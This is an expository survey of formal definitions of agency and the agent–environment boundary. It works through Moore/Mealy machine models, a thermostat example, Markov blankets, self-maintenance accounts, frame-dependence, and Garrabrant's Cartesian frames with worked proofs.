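# Formal definitions of agency and how they distinguish agents from their environments

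## Agents and environments as coupled systems

An agent, in the sense common to philosophy, biology and artificial intelligence research, is a system that steers what happens toward a goal. Agency is the capacity to do this, and researchers who formalize it try to state mathematically which systems have it and where each of them ends and its environment begins. This is difficult because agents obey the same physical laws as everything else. Someone who knew enough physics could in principle predict a person walking down a hill, a thermostat heating a hut on the slope and a rock rolling past them without using the word "agent". This raises the question of what calling one of them an agent adds.

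In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take the philosopher Daniel Dennett's examples of a rock and a thermostat and ask what principle could decide which of them has agency. The rock seems easy to classify, but opinion is divided on the thermostat. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) report in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that some authors class even simple feedback devices, including guided torpedoes, as agents, while others insist that such devices only behave as if they were agents. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) want a theory to explain the difference between an act, which an agent performs, and a mere happening, which has purely mechanical causes. The dispute is about what fact beyond the thermostat's behaviour, if any, would make that behaviour an act.

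### The standard model

Most formal definitions of agency start from the same model, often called the sensorimotor loop. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the environment changes and returns an observation, and the agent's internal state changes in response. Here, an action is any output that reaches the environment, and an observation is any input the agent receives from it.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, give a version simple enough to compute by hand. Fix a set A of actions and a set S of observations, which together form the interface. The agent is a Moore machine, which has three parts:

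- a set X of internal states;
- a readout function r: X → A, which gives the action that goes with each state;
- an update function u: X × S → X, which gives the next state from the present state and the latest observation.

The environment is a Mealy machine. It has a set Y of states and a single evolution function e: Y × A → Y × S, which maps the environment's state and the agent's action to a new state and an observation.

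In the theory of computation, a Moore machine's output depends only on its state, whereas a Mealy machine's output can also depend on its current input. Treating the agent as a Moore machine and the environment as a Mealy machine fixes the order of events within a step: the agent's state determines an action, the environment responds to it, and the agent's state then updates. If both were Mealy machines, each output could depend on the other, and neither could then be computed first.

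Coupling the two machines produces a closed system, one with no input from outside. Its state is a pair (x, y), and its update rule is

h(x, y) = (u(x, s), y′), where (y′, s) = e(y, r(x)).

Choose a starting pair and everything afterwards follows. Other versions let chance into the updates, but the loop stays the same.

This model describes how a system changes and how it connects to its surroundings, so it fits every physical system. For a person, the state is the condition of the brain and body, the actions are movements, and the observations are sensory input. For a rock on a hillside, the state is its position and velocity, the action is the force it exerts on the hillside, and the observation is the force the hillside exerts on it. Newton's laws supply the rock's update function.

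### A thermostat and a room

For example, a room's temperature can be 0, 1 or 2. With the heater on, the temperature rises by one at each step, to a maximum of 2. With the heater off, it falls by one, to a minimum of 0. In symbols, Y = {0, 1, 2} and A = {on, off}. The evolution function is e(y, a) = (y′, y′), where y′ = min(y + 1, 2) if a is "on" and y′ = max(y − 1, 0) if a is "off". The new temperature appears twice because it is both the new state and the observation.

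The thermostat stores its last reading, so X = {0, 1, 2} and u(x, s) = s. It switches the heater on when the stored reading is 0 or 1 and off when it is 2, so r(0) = r(1) = on and r(2) = off. The owner wants the room at 1 or 2. In the run below, the room and the stored reading both start at 0.

| Step | Stored reading | Heater | New temperature | New stored reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | on | 1 | 1 |
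| 2 | 1 | on | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | off | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | on | 2 | 2 |

From the first step onwards the room alternates between 1 and 2 and never leaves the desired range. This depends on the starting pair, though. Suppose the room is at 1 but the thermostat still holds an old reading of 2. It switches the heater off, and the room drops to 0, outside the desired range, before the thermostat acts on a new reading and brings it back. Success therefore depends on the states of both the room and the thermostat, even when the room starts at a desired temperature.

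The desired temperatures are not part of X, Y, r, u or e. Virgo and colleagues call such a set of desired states the good set, and they hold that the observer imposes it. An experimenter could check the two machines against the physical device, but Virgo and colleagues do not expect to find the good set among the device's physical properties, because it concerns what should happen. An owner who kept ice in the room would call the thermostat a failure after watching the same run.

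### Either side could be the agent

Agents and environments can also be defined without states, using only the actions and observations that pass between them. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent as a function that takes a history, the sequence of actions and observations so far, and returns a probability for each possible next action. Such a function is called a policy. The thermostat's policy is very simple because it depends only on the latest reading. The paper defines an environment as a function that takes a history ending in an action and returns a probability for each possible observation. Abel and colleagues point out that swapping the set of actions with the set of observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

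The machines can be swapped in the same way. Suppose the room is the Moore machine, with its temperature as both state and output and the heater setting as its input, and the thermostat is a Mealy machine that takes in a temperature and returns a heater setting within the same step. Starting from 0, the temperatures run 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, as before, but the room is now in the agent's place. It "acts" by presenting a temperature and "observes" whether the heater is on, and with some effort one could describe it as operating the thermostat's switch to keep the heat coming. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that there is nothing inherently "agent-like" about a Moore machine, and that they chose which side gets which machine for modelling convenience. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also treats the two sides symmetrically. It models a computable agent and environment as two Turing machines (idealised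 computers that read and write symbols on tapes), and the output tape of each machine is the input tape of the other.

Ohmura and colleagues cite this symmetry as a reason to reject the Moore-machine model of agency. The objection seems right if the model is meant as a definition, but it has less force against Virgo and colleagues, who use the machines to describe the dynamics and let the observer decide separately which system is the agent. Either way, a definition of agency has to add something to the coupled equations, and to single out the thermostat, it must add something that the room lacks and the thermostat has.

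Abel and colleagues speculate that an input-output system is an agent if and only if it has non-zero empowerment and non-zero plasticity. Empowerment measures how much a system's actions can influence what it later observes, and plasticity measures how much its observations can influence what it later does. A device whose outputs don't depend on its inputs has no plasticity, so it fails the test. But the paper's main theorem is that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If a thermostat qualifies as an agent relative to its room, the room therefore also qualifies relative to the thermostat. The criterion identifies pairs of systems that influence each other, but not which member of a pair is the agent.

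### Behaviour and architecture

The missing condition may also lie inside the system. A policy specifies what a system does at its interface, but not how the system does it. For example, any of three devices could sit in the thermostat's casing.

The simplest device is the one above, which stores a reading and maps it to a switch position. A more elaborate device also contains a copy of the room's heating rule. It computes the next temperature for each switch position, discards any position that would take the room outside the desired range, and chooses "off" if both remain, to save fuel. Only "on" remains at readings of 0 and 1, while both remain at 2, so its policy is the same as the simplest device's. The last device holds a look-up table that lists an action for every possible sequence of readings. Sequences of ten readings alone need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, rows, but the table can produce exactly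 the same actions as the other two devices.

These devices share the same behaviour but differ in architecture, meaning their internal parts and how those parts work together. Behaviour is what a system does at its interface or, more loosely, what it brings about beyond it. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) represents behaviour alone with an object called a transducer. A transducer gives a probability for each possible output and, once an output and an input have occurred, a new transducer for the remaining steps. It contains no information about internal states, so distinct machines can have the same transducer. For example, relabelling a machine's states gives a different machine with the same transducer.

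*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* offers a working hypothesis that an agent-like architecture consists of a world model, a planning module and a representation of the system's values. The planning thermostat has a crude version of each, while the table has none. Good performance in a single small room clearly doesn't require these parts, but whether good performance across enough different environments would require them is an open question. It cannot yet be stated as a conjecture that someone could prove or refute, because most of the objects involved still lack definitions.

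Some writers conclude that behaviour is the wrong thing to examine. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) notes that a system's surroundings can prevent it from doing what it otherwise could. If a fuse blows in the heater, for example, the room goes cold even though nothing in the thermostat has changed. The paper also argues that a thermostat is not a true agent because it merely reacts, with no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives. The planning thermostat does evaluate alternatives, in a limited way, but it switches the heater exactly as the ordinary one does, so applying this criterion requires examining a system's internal workings.

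Architecture can also affect what happens when circumstances change. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines wiring a thermostat's output to an air conditioner, so that it cools the room it was built to warm. In the three-temperature room, "on" would now lower the temperature and "off" would raise it. From 0 or 1, the simple thermostat drives the room to 0 and holds it there with the cooler running. The planning thermostat does no better while its copy of the room's rule is out of date, but if someone corrects that copy, the same planning procedure brings the room back into range. The simple thermostat has no such copy, so someone would have to redesign its response to each reading.

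### What definitions add

Researchers have proposed definitions based on behaviour and on internal states. Working from behaviour, McGregor and colleagues couple a policy to an environment that also emits a success signal, and ask whether any other policy would be more likely to produce at least one success. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) looks at internal states, and sets out when an observer can consistently treat them as beliefs held in pursuit of a goal. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the decision-maker sees only part of the situation.) Levine describes agency as a matter of degree, with thermostats near the bottom and people near the top, and begins a definition by giving the agent a world model and either a utility function or a distribution over the observations it would like to receive. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues start from an older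 list of conditions: having a boundary, being the source of one's own actions, having a goal, and adapting to input in pursuit of it. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice by the observer. For example, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has a goal if "set the temperature to 20 degrees" counts as one.

Ohmura and colleagues want a mechanism that does not depend on an observer's interpretation. In their model, a continuous physical level, covering both body and environment, adjusts itself by feedback until certain equations hold. A separate discrete level inside the agent contains the equations and changes them by its own law, which they identify with the "I". An act begins when the equations change. This gives the agent something that a room lacks, but the agent may still be a Moore machine, since one could combine the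 equations and the body into a single state with a single update rule. The proposal is better read as a condition on a system's architecture. A record of inputs and outputs would not show whether a system meets that condition, because a look-up table could produce the same record.

The thermostat example also counted the heater as part of the room, though none of the equations require this. An engineer who sells the heater and thermostat as one unit would count the heater as part of the agent. The agent's action would then be to give off heat, and the temperatures would still run 0, 1, 2, 1, 2.

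## Where the boundary between agent and environment lies

In the thermostat example, the temperatures are the same whether the heater belongs to the thermostat or to the room, so an observer can't use them to determine where the thermostat ends. The same difficulty arises for a cell in a pond or a person holding a stick. Some researchers look for the boundary in the statistics of a system or in the processes that sustain the system. Others argue that there is no boundary until someone chooses a frame of reference.

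### Statistical boundaries

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from the rest. Let I stand for the variables inside, E for those outside and B for those in between. B is a Markov blanket if I and E are independent once B is given:

p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) · p(e | b).

Someone who knows the state of the blanket therefore learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside.

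For example, suppose a thermostat hangs in a room whose window is open half the time. The air at the sensor is cold with probability 0.8 when the window is open and 0.2 when it is closed. The thermostat reads "cold" with probability 0.9 in cold air and 0.1 in warm air. The chance of a "cold" reading is then 0.74 with the window open and 0.26 with it closed, so the reading carries information about the window. But if we already know that the air at the sensor is cold, the chance is 0.9 whether the window is open or closed. The air at the sensor is a Markov blanket between the window and the reading.

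The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle uses such blankets to separate living things from their surroundings. It divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. It treats a system that persists as if it were minimising free energy, a quantity never smaller than the surprise, −log p(s), of its sensory state s. A fish that stays in water, for instance, keeps to sensory states that are probable for a fish.

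Far too many things have a Markov blanket for it to distinguish agents from everything else. Replacing the thermostat with a glass thermometer that has the same error rates changes none of the probabilities above, yet few people would call a thermometer an agent. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) raises a related objection to the free energy principle, that pendulums, power grids and candles may fit the same kind of probabilistic description as organisms. The paper keeps Markov blankets as a modelling tool but doesn't treat them as a criterion of agency.

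A statistical method can still find the interface between two interacting processes, but only after someone has split the world into them. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) group environment states into one perception if they have the same influence on the agent's next internal state, whatever its current internal state. They group the agent's internal states into actions in the same way, by their influence on the environment. In the three-temperature room, stored readings of 0 and 1 have the same effect on the room, and a stored reading of 2 has a different effect. The method therefore finds two actions, {0, 1} and {2}, which correspond to "on" and "off", without being given any information about the heater. Biehl and Polani prove that adding these perceptions and actions to the model as extra variables leaves the original probabilities unchanged,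 so they capture all the influence between the two sides.

### Patterns that hold together

Splitting a world into fixed sets of variables doesn't work well for things that move. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, a glider is a small cluster of "on" cells that travels across the grid. It occupies different cells as it moves, so it can't be identified with any fixed set of cells. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, therefore looks for agents among patterns in space and time. He models the world as a multivariate Markov chain, in which many variables change in discrete steps and the probabilities for each step depend only on the step before. A pattern, such as the whole track of a glider, consists of definite values for some of these variables at one or more times.

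To decide which patterns count as entities, Biehl cuts a pattern x into parts x₁, …, xₙ and computes

log₂ [ p(x) / (p(x₁) · … · p(xₙ)) ].

This number is positive when the parts occur together more often than they would if they were independent. A pattern's complete local integration is the lowest value over all possible cuts, and the pattern is an entity if that value is positive. For example, if two cells always match and are each on half the time, the pattern "on, on" has probability 1/2 and so does each part, which gives log₂ 2 = 1. If we add an unrelated coin toss, the pattern "on, on, heads" has probability 1/4, and a cut between the cells and the coin gives log₂ 1 = 0, so the enlarged pattern is not an entity.

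A pattern that already extends through time doesn't have to be matched from one moment to the next. Methods that pick out structures one moment at a time do require this matching, and when two similar structures collide, these methods don't determine which of the earlier ones, if either, has survived. Biehl finds this problem in Friston's 2013 account of organisms as Markov blankets.

Partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones, so each part of an organism makes the others more probable, and the measure captures this. But Biehl acknowledges that soap bubbles have this property too, and the thesis contains no definition of goals that would separate organisms from bubbles. The calculation is also infeasible for large systems without heavy approximation.

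It does define action, as do Biehl and Polani. An entity acts at a given moment if another possible entity could have been in the same place, with exactly the same surroundings, and gone on differently, so what comes next can't be predicted from the surroundings alone. The thermostat passes this test if every starting pair is possible. In a room at 1, a stored reading of 1 leads to a next reading of 2, while a stored reading of 2 leads to 0. Unfortunately, the room also passes. With a stored reading of 0, a room at 0 goes to 1 and a room at 1 goes to 2. The definition also counts purely random events as actions, and Biehl and Polani rely on the choice of entities, or on a future account of goals, to exclude them.

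### Where detail stops mattering

A boundary can also come from abstraction, the replacement of a detailed description with a summary. Whatever lies between two distant things filters out the detail about each. The motion of the plasma inside a star affects a distant star almost entirely through the first star's total mass, momentum and position. Similarly, someone looking at a laptop screen sees the number a program prints but not the voltages in the transistors.

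On this view, an agent's actions summarize everything about its internal workings that matters far away, and its observations summarize everything about distant things that matters to it. The boundary lies where the rest of the detail is lost. For example, air at the far end of a room responds to whether a thermostat has turned the heater on, but not to the movements of individual electrons in the thermostat's switch.

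This explains why the exact position of the boundary often matters little. An observer can draw a person's boundary at the eye, the light-sensitive cells or the optic nerve, and the summary of distant objects stays nearly the same. The same idea also implies that agents can be mistaken about their own observations, because the signal that reaches them may be a noisy version of that summary. But what counts as "far away" depends on the available instruments, since an engineer with a probe can read the laptop's voltages. A star has this kind of boundary as much as a person does, so abstraction shows how an agent could have a boundary but not which bounded systems are agents.

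### Conditions on agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, propose three conditions that they consider necessary and jointly sufficient:

- individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings;
- interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of its interaction with them;
- normativity: it regulates that interaction according to its own goals or norms.

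A gas in a container lacks individuality because the container sets its limits. A kitten being warmed by its mother is an individual and gets what it needs, but the mother is the source of the interaction. Someone with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremors, but the tremors follow no norm. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions because it is an individual, it is the source of its swimming, and the swimming follows a norm.

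Being the source of an action is surprisingly hard to define. Energy is a poor guide, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical influence is not much better: someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it differ for only a split second, after which gravity dominates both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues instead look for a system that changes the terms of its own interaction. They write

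dS/dt = F_Q(S, E), dE/dt = G_Q(S, E), Δp = H_T(S), with p in Q.

Here S is the agent's state, E the environment's, and Q the set of conditions that govern how the two interact. The first two equations treat agent and environment alike. The third applies only during some interval T, when the agent's state changes one of the conditions, p. For example, the diver's muscles change the condition from firm contact with the ground to free fall.

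Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that this account is incomplete, and the thermostat shows one difficulty. A modeller could treat the heater switch as a condition that affects how the room cools and that the thermostat changes. But the modeller could also treat the switch as one more variable in the room, and then the thermostat and the room look alike again.

### The argument from reference frames

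In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that every condition on agency involves a choice like this. They divide normativity into having a goal and adapting in pursuit of it, which makes four conditions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A system has agency only if it meets all four conditions.
2. Nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries.
3. Whether a system is the source of its actions can depend on which variables an observer includes in a causal model.
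4. Whether it meaningfully has a goal depends on a principle for setting trivial goals aside.
5. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation.
6. Therefore, whether it has agency depends on these four choices, which together form a reference frame.

For the second premise, they borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, who may use it as an extension of the body or handle it as an object. They also cite Jiang's work on learning programs, in which the best policy can change with the boundary. The third premise comes from Kenton and colleagues, who developed a method for finding agents in causal models and noted that its results depend on the choice of variables. For the fourth, they point out that any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for every outcome, so behaviour alone can't determine what the goal is. The fifth rests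 on the fact that a fixed policy can still give different outputs for different inputs.

The thermostat example supports part of this. If the heater is outside the agent, the blown fuse is a fault in the environment and the agent's policy is unchanged. If the heater is inside the agent, the same fault changes the agent's policy, because the agent no longer heats a cold room.

Moving the sensor has a similar effect. Suppose the thermostat holds an old reading of 2 while the room is at 1. If the sensor and its memory are inside the agent, the agent has the temperature wrong. If they are outside, only the switching rule remains inside, and it responds correctly to a false observation. The room behaves the same way in both descriptions.

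These moves change where the fault lies, but not whether the thermostat is an agent. Drawing the boundary around the whole room does change that, because the combined system has no input to adapt to. One could object that this is simply a different system, but Abel and colleagues anticipate the objection and say that their argument does not rest on boundaries alone. Even if the boundary stays around the thermostat, whether it adapts depends on what counts as adaptation. Its heater setting varies with the temperature reading, so it adapts if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the rule connecting the two counts, because that rule never varies.

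Showing that each of the four conditions depends on the reference frame does not show that their combination does, because a system might fail at least one of them in every frame. The inference works for the thermostat if it meets all four conditions in some frame, since an observer can then reverse the verdict by changing the standard for adaptation. But the premises cover only "nearly all" agents or particular cases, while the conclusion covers every measurement of agency. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a formal proof nor a mathematical definition of a reference frame, although Cartesian frames provide a way to compare different divisions of a world into agent and environment.

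They also leave open how to choose between frames. One option they mention is to prefer the frame that best predicts or explains a system. If such a frame exists, the question of whether a system is an agent could have a best answer even though it depends on the frame.

### Systems that produce their own boundaries

Barandiaran and colleagues reject the idea that an observer has to supply the boundary. If an agent needs an observer to mark its boundary, they argue, then the observer, who is also an agent, needs another observer, and so on without end. This argument does not seem decisive against Abel and colleagues, whose reference frames are sets of commitments and need not involve a person.

 

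The positive proposal, which is stronger, is to search a collection of processes for a network in which each process depends on at least one other member, enables at least one other, and would run down in isolation. In a cell, for example, metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that metabolism needs. Sugar in the surrounding water feeds the network but belongs to the environment, because the network does not produce it.

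Norms follow from the same organisation. Some conditions allow the network to continue and others destroy it, so it can succeed or fail by a standard that no observer has set. The system is an agent if it also changes its interaction with the environment in ways that help it continue. A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, whether or not the heater counts as part of it, because the sensor doesn't decay when someone disconnects the heater and neither part rebuilds the other.

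Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, defends the same view by comparing energies. A whispered word carries about 10⁻⁹ joules and can prompt millions of people to travel to another country, whereas pushing them there would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. But a thermostat's switch also releases far more energy than it uses, so the comparison alone does not identify agents. The argument also depends on the claim that self-maintaining systems have norms of their own.

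López-Díaz and Gershenson also consider where norms come from. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but a user assigns the thermostat its function, while a cell's parts have functions because they help keep the cell going. López-Díaz and Gershenson criticise Barandiaran and colleagues for making agency too easy to achieve. This seems unfair, because *Defining Agency* explicitly requires a system to generate its own norms.

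Their own contribution is to account for time. The structures that keep an organism going act, decay and regenerate at different rates, so a description of a single moment cannot show self-maintenance. They call a system autonomous if it regenerates these structures and goal-directed if its activity tends to keep it viable. To count as an agent, the system must also have an organisation that itself adjusts how the system interacts with the environment in anticipation of possible futures, so a cell that only repaired itself would not be an agent.

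Ohmura and colleagues also aim to find agency in the system itself, but they don't base their account on self-maintenance. They place the important boundary between the two levels of their model and set aside how an agent sets its outer boundary. They concede that it is not yet clear how their system would arrive at meaningful goals.

Someone who accepts frame-dependence can reply that an observer must still decide which processes to list and how long to wait for them to run down. Barandiaran and colleagues allow networks of chemical reactions, brain activity and social habits to overlap, so one body may contain several boundaries. But once the list of processes is fixed, experiments can test whether one depends on another. Self-maintenance therefore narrows the choice of boundary considerably without eliminating it. The drawback is that it excludes ordinary robots, however capable they are,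 because their unity comes from their construction and their designers' purposes.

### Memory and control across the line

Even a clear boundary may not contain everything an agent relies on. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, study memory in the environment. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that some other observation came earlier. If a reader only ever finds a folded page after seeing it unfolded, for instance, the fold is an artifact. They prove that a history H containing an artifact can lose at least one observation without losing any information about the next one:

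I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′),

where I is mutual information, Oₜ₊₁ is the next observation and H′ is the shortened history.

They then trained simple learning programs to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. A program with 16 adjustable weights for each action, which could see the shortest path marked on the floor, collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no visible path. By their definition, the smaller program had moved some of its memory into the environment. But the experimenters had drawn that path, so it guided the program at least as much as it recorded the program's past. Martin and colleagues also report evidence of the effect in an experiment where a path forms during the interaction, which is closer to ordinary memory. With other fixed paths, they found the effect in some cases but not others.

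In agents built from language models, the boundary can divide the components that control behaviour. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common design in which a model produces text, including requests to use tools, and a program called the runtime carries them out. The runtime also stores memories, enforces permissions and decides when to retry or stop. The model has access to this information only when the runtime writes it into the model's input. The same model can therefore be reliable or unstable depending on the runtime.

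If the agent is only the model, its actions are pieces of text, and a new retry rule changes its environment. If the agent also includes the runtime, its actions are the searches and programs that the runtime executes, and the new rule changes its policy, just as the blown fuse changed the thermostat's policy when the heater was part of the thermostat. The boundary could also lie further out. *Transforming Agency* (2024) notes that a language model without a robotic body cannot pick up an umbrella, but it can tell a person to take one or signal a car's controller to close a window.

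Developers can also shift control from the runtime to the model without changing the boundary between them. A model trained on the results of long sequences of tool use can learn when to stop, which tool to choose and how to recover from errors, all of which the runtime might previously have controlled. The interface between the two may look the same afterwards.

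## Cartesian frames: maps between ways of dividing a world

An observer can count a heater as part of a thermostat or as part of the room, and a runtime as part of an agent or as part of its environment. Cartesian frames let us compare such divisions mathematically by providing an object that represents a single division and a rule for translating one division into another. A Cartesian frame represents only what each side could do and what would result. The reference frames of Abel and colleagues are unrelated and also include standards for goals and adaptation.

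Scott Garrabrant developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety. As Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines it, a frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of:

- a set A of agent options;
- a set E of environment options;
- an evaluation function A × E → W, which gives the world a · e that results when the agent takes option a and the environment takes option e.

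A frame is easiest to read as a table, with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each of the environment's options and a world in each cell. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, compare this table to the decision matrices that philosophers use to analyse choices. Unlike the Moore and Mealy machines, a frame has no internal states, time steps, inputs or outputs. An option can be a single act or a policy for a whole lifetime, and a world can be a moment or a complete history.

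### The umbrella example

Garrabrant's main example is a person who may or may not carry an umbrella on a day that may be rainy or sunny. There are four worlds, W = {ur, us, nr, ns}, where ur means "umbrella, rain", ns means "no umbrella, sun", and so on. If the person must decide without knowing the weather, the frame is C₁:

| C₁ | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |

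If the person knows the weather before deciding, there are two more options, both of them conditional policies. This gives the frame C₂:

| C₂ | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | ur | us |
| No umbrella | nr | ns |
| Umbrella only in rain | ur | ns |
| Umbrella only in sun | nr | us |

A property of the world is a subset S of W. For example, "it rains" is {ur, nr}. Garrabrant defines four things that an agent can do with a property:

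- It can ensure S if at least one row lies entirely inside S.
- It can prevent S if at least one row lies entirely outside S.
- It can control S if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It can observe S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option that amounts to "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁".

The last definition needs a more exact statement. The combined option a must satisfy, for every e in E,

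a · e = a₀ · e if a · e is in S, and a · e = a₁ · e if a · e is not in S.

In both frames the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because the "umbrella" row lies inside {ur, us} and the "no umbrella" row lies outside it. In C₂ the agent also controls {ur, ns}, the set of worlds where it has an umbrella exactly when it rains.

Rain is observable in C₂ but not in C₁. Let a₀ be "umbrella" and a₁ be "no umbrella". Combining them requires a row that gives ur in rain and ns in sun, and C₁ has no such row. C₂ has a row for every way of assigning "umbrella" or "no umbrella" to the two kinds of weather, so for any two rows it also has the row that matches the first in rain and the second in sun.

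Observing something, in this sense, means being able to make one's choice depend on it. The definition doesn't mention sensors or signals. It is strict, because a single missing combination makes a property unobservable.

### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

Control theory, the engineering study of how to steer systems, uses "controllability" and "observability" differently. nLab's *controllability and observability* describes the first as the capacity to control a system's state and the second as the capacity to detect that state from observations. An engineer can want both for the same state, but in a Cartesian frame no property can be both controllable and observable if the environment has at least one option.

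The proof starts by supposing that S is observable and that some column e contains a world a₀ · e outside S and a world a₁ · e inside S. Since S is observable, some option a amounts to "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". If a · e is in S, then it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, then it equals a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictory, so if S is observable, every column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it. But if the agent controls S, one row lies entirely inside S and another lies entirely outside, so every column contains worlds of both kinds.

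The theorem allows for a thermostat, which both measures and changes the temperature, because the temperature it measures is earlier than the one it changes. In the room from the thermostat example, suppose the worlds are two-step histories and the agent's options are all the ways of setting the heater at each step according to the starting temperature. The starting temperature is then observable. Whether the room ends at 1 or above is controllable, because two steps of heating always bring it to 1 or above and two steps of cooling always bring it to 0. The theorem therefore suggests that observable facts are settled before controllable ones, although the definition of a frame does not involve time.

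These definitions have some odd results. Garrabrant adds a third column to C₂ in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born, so every row has the same world, m, in that column. The agent now controls nothing, because controlling a set requires one row that lies inside it and another that avoids it, which is impossible when every row contains m. The agent can still ensure "there is an umbrella or a meteor". It can also "observe" the meteor, even though the agent does not exist when the meteor strikes, because all its options have the same result in that column and the condition for observing holds trivially.

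### Maps between frames

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same worlds. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g: A → B and h: F → E, such that

g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) for every a in A and every f in F.

The map g runs forward and h runs backward because together they describe how C's agent would act in D's environment. If the agent takes option a from A and the environment takes option f from F, neither table has a cell for that pair. We can use g to translate a into an option of D's agent and look up the result in D's table, or use h to translate f into an option of C's environment and look it up in C's table. The equation requires both methods to give the same world.

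If h ran forward instead, from E to F, it could miss some of D's environment options, and the outcomes under those options would be unconstrained. For example, one could map C₂ into the meteor frame by sending rain to rain and sun to sun. Every cell would match, even though C₂'s agent can ensure that it has an umbrella and the meteor frame's agent can't. Because h runs backward, it must map the meteor to an environment option in C₂ with matching outcomes, and there is none. A morphism does run from the meteor frame to C₂, since C₂'s agent has the same options and doesn't face the meteor.

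If there is a morphism from C to D, then D's agent can therefore ensure anything that C's agent can. If row a of C lies entirely inside S, then g(a) ⋆ f = a · h(f) is in S for every f, so row g(a) of D lies inside S too. The glossary *cartesian frames definitions* uses morphisms to define ensuring itself: C's agent can ensure S when there is a morphism from 1_S to C, where 1_S is the frame with a single agent option and one column for each world in S. Such a morphism picks out one row of C and matches each cell in it to a world in S, so it exists exactly when some row of C lies entirely inside S.

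Let g send "umbrella" to "umbrella" and "no umbrella" to "no umbrella", and let h send rain to rain and sun to sun. The pair (g, h) is a morphism from C₁ to C₂ because all four cells match.

No morphism runs back from C₂ to C₁. Suppose there were one, (g, h). For any option a of C₂, the equation requires g(a) · r in C₁ to equal a · h(r) in C₂, where r is rain. The left side is always a rainy world, so h(r) must be rain, and by the same reasoning h must send sun to sun. If a is "umbrella only in rain", it gives ur in rain, so g(a) must be "umbrella". But a gives ns in sun, so g(a) must also be "no umbrella", which is a contradiction.

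Garrabrant reads a morphism from C to D as showing that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. The umbrella example fits this reading, but morphisms preserve what an agent can guarantee without always preserving what it can observe. Suppose a third person always carries an umbrella. Their frame has a single row, (ur, us), and there is a morphism from it to C₁. Rain is observable in the one-row frame because there are no other options to combine. It is unobservable in C₁ and observable again in C₂. Adding an option can make rain unobservable when the conditional policies that combine it with the existing options are missing.

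"Strength" also covers two different advantages, having more options and facing fewer obstacles. For example, one frame might describe a contract that takes effect only if both the agent and the environment sign, while another has one row, one column and the world "no contract". There is a morphism from the one-cell frame to the contract frame because the agent can refuse to sign, and one in the other direction because the environment might refuse. Each agent is therefore at least as strong as the other in Garrabrant's sense, even though a contract is possible only in the first frame.

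### Swapping the two sides

Every frame has a dual, formed by swapping A with E, which swaps the table's rows and columns. In the dual of C₁, the weather takes the agent's place. By the definitions above, the weather controls whether it rains and cannot observe whether anyone is carrying an umbrella. A morphism (g, h) from C to D becomes a morphism (h, g) from D's dual to C's dual, so every comparison reverses direction.

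Mathematicians studied these tables and their symmetry, under the name of Chu spaces, before they were applied to agents. *A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions* (2025) defines a Chu space in general as two objects and a map from their combination to a fixed third object. When the objects are sets and the third is W, the result is a Cartesian frame. Duality swaps the two objects, whatever they represent. The person and the weather therefore have the same mathematical role, and only the interpretation makes one of them an agent.

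### When two frames are the same

Two frames can have different tables and still describe the same situation. If two rows agree in every column, the agent gains nothing from having both. Garrabrant and colleagues delete duplicate rows and columns, and call two frames biextensionally equivalent if the remaining tables match after relabelling rows and columns.

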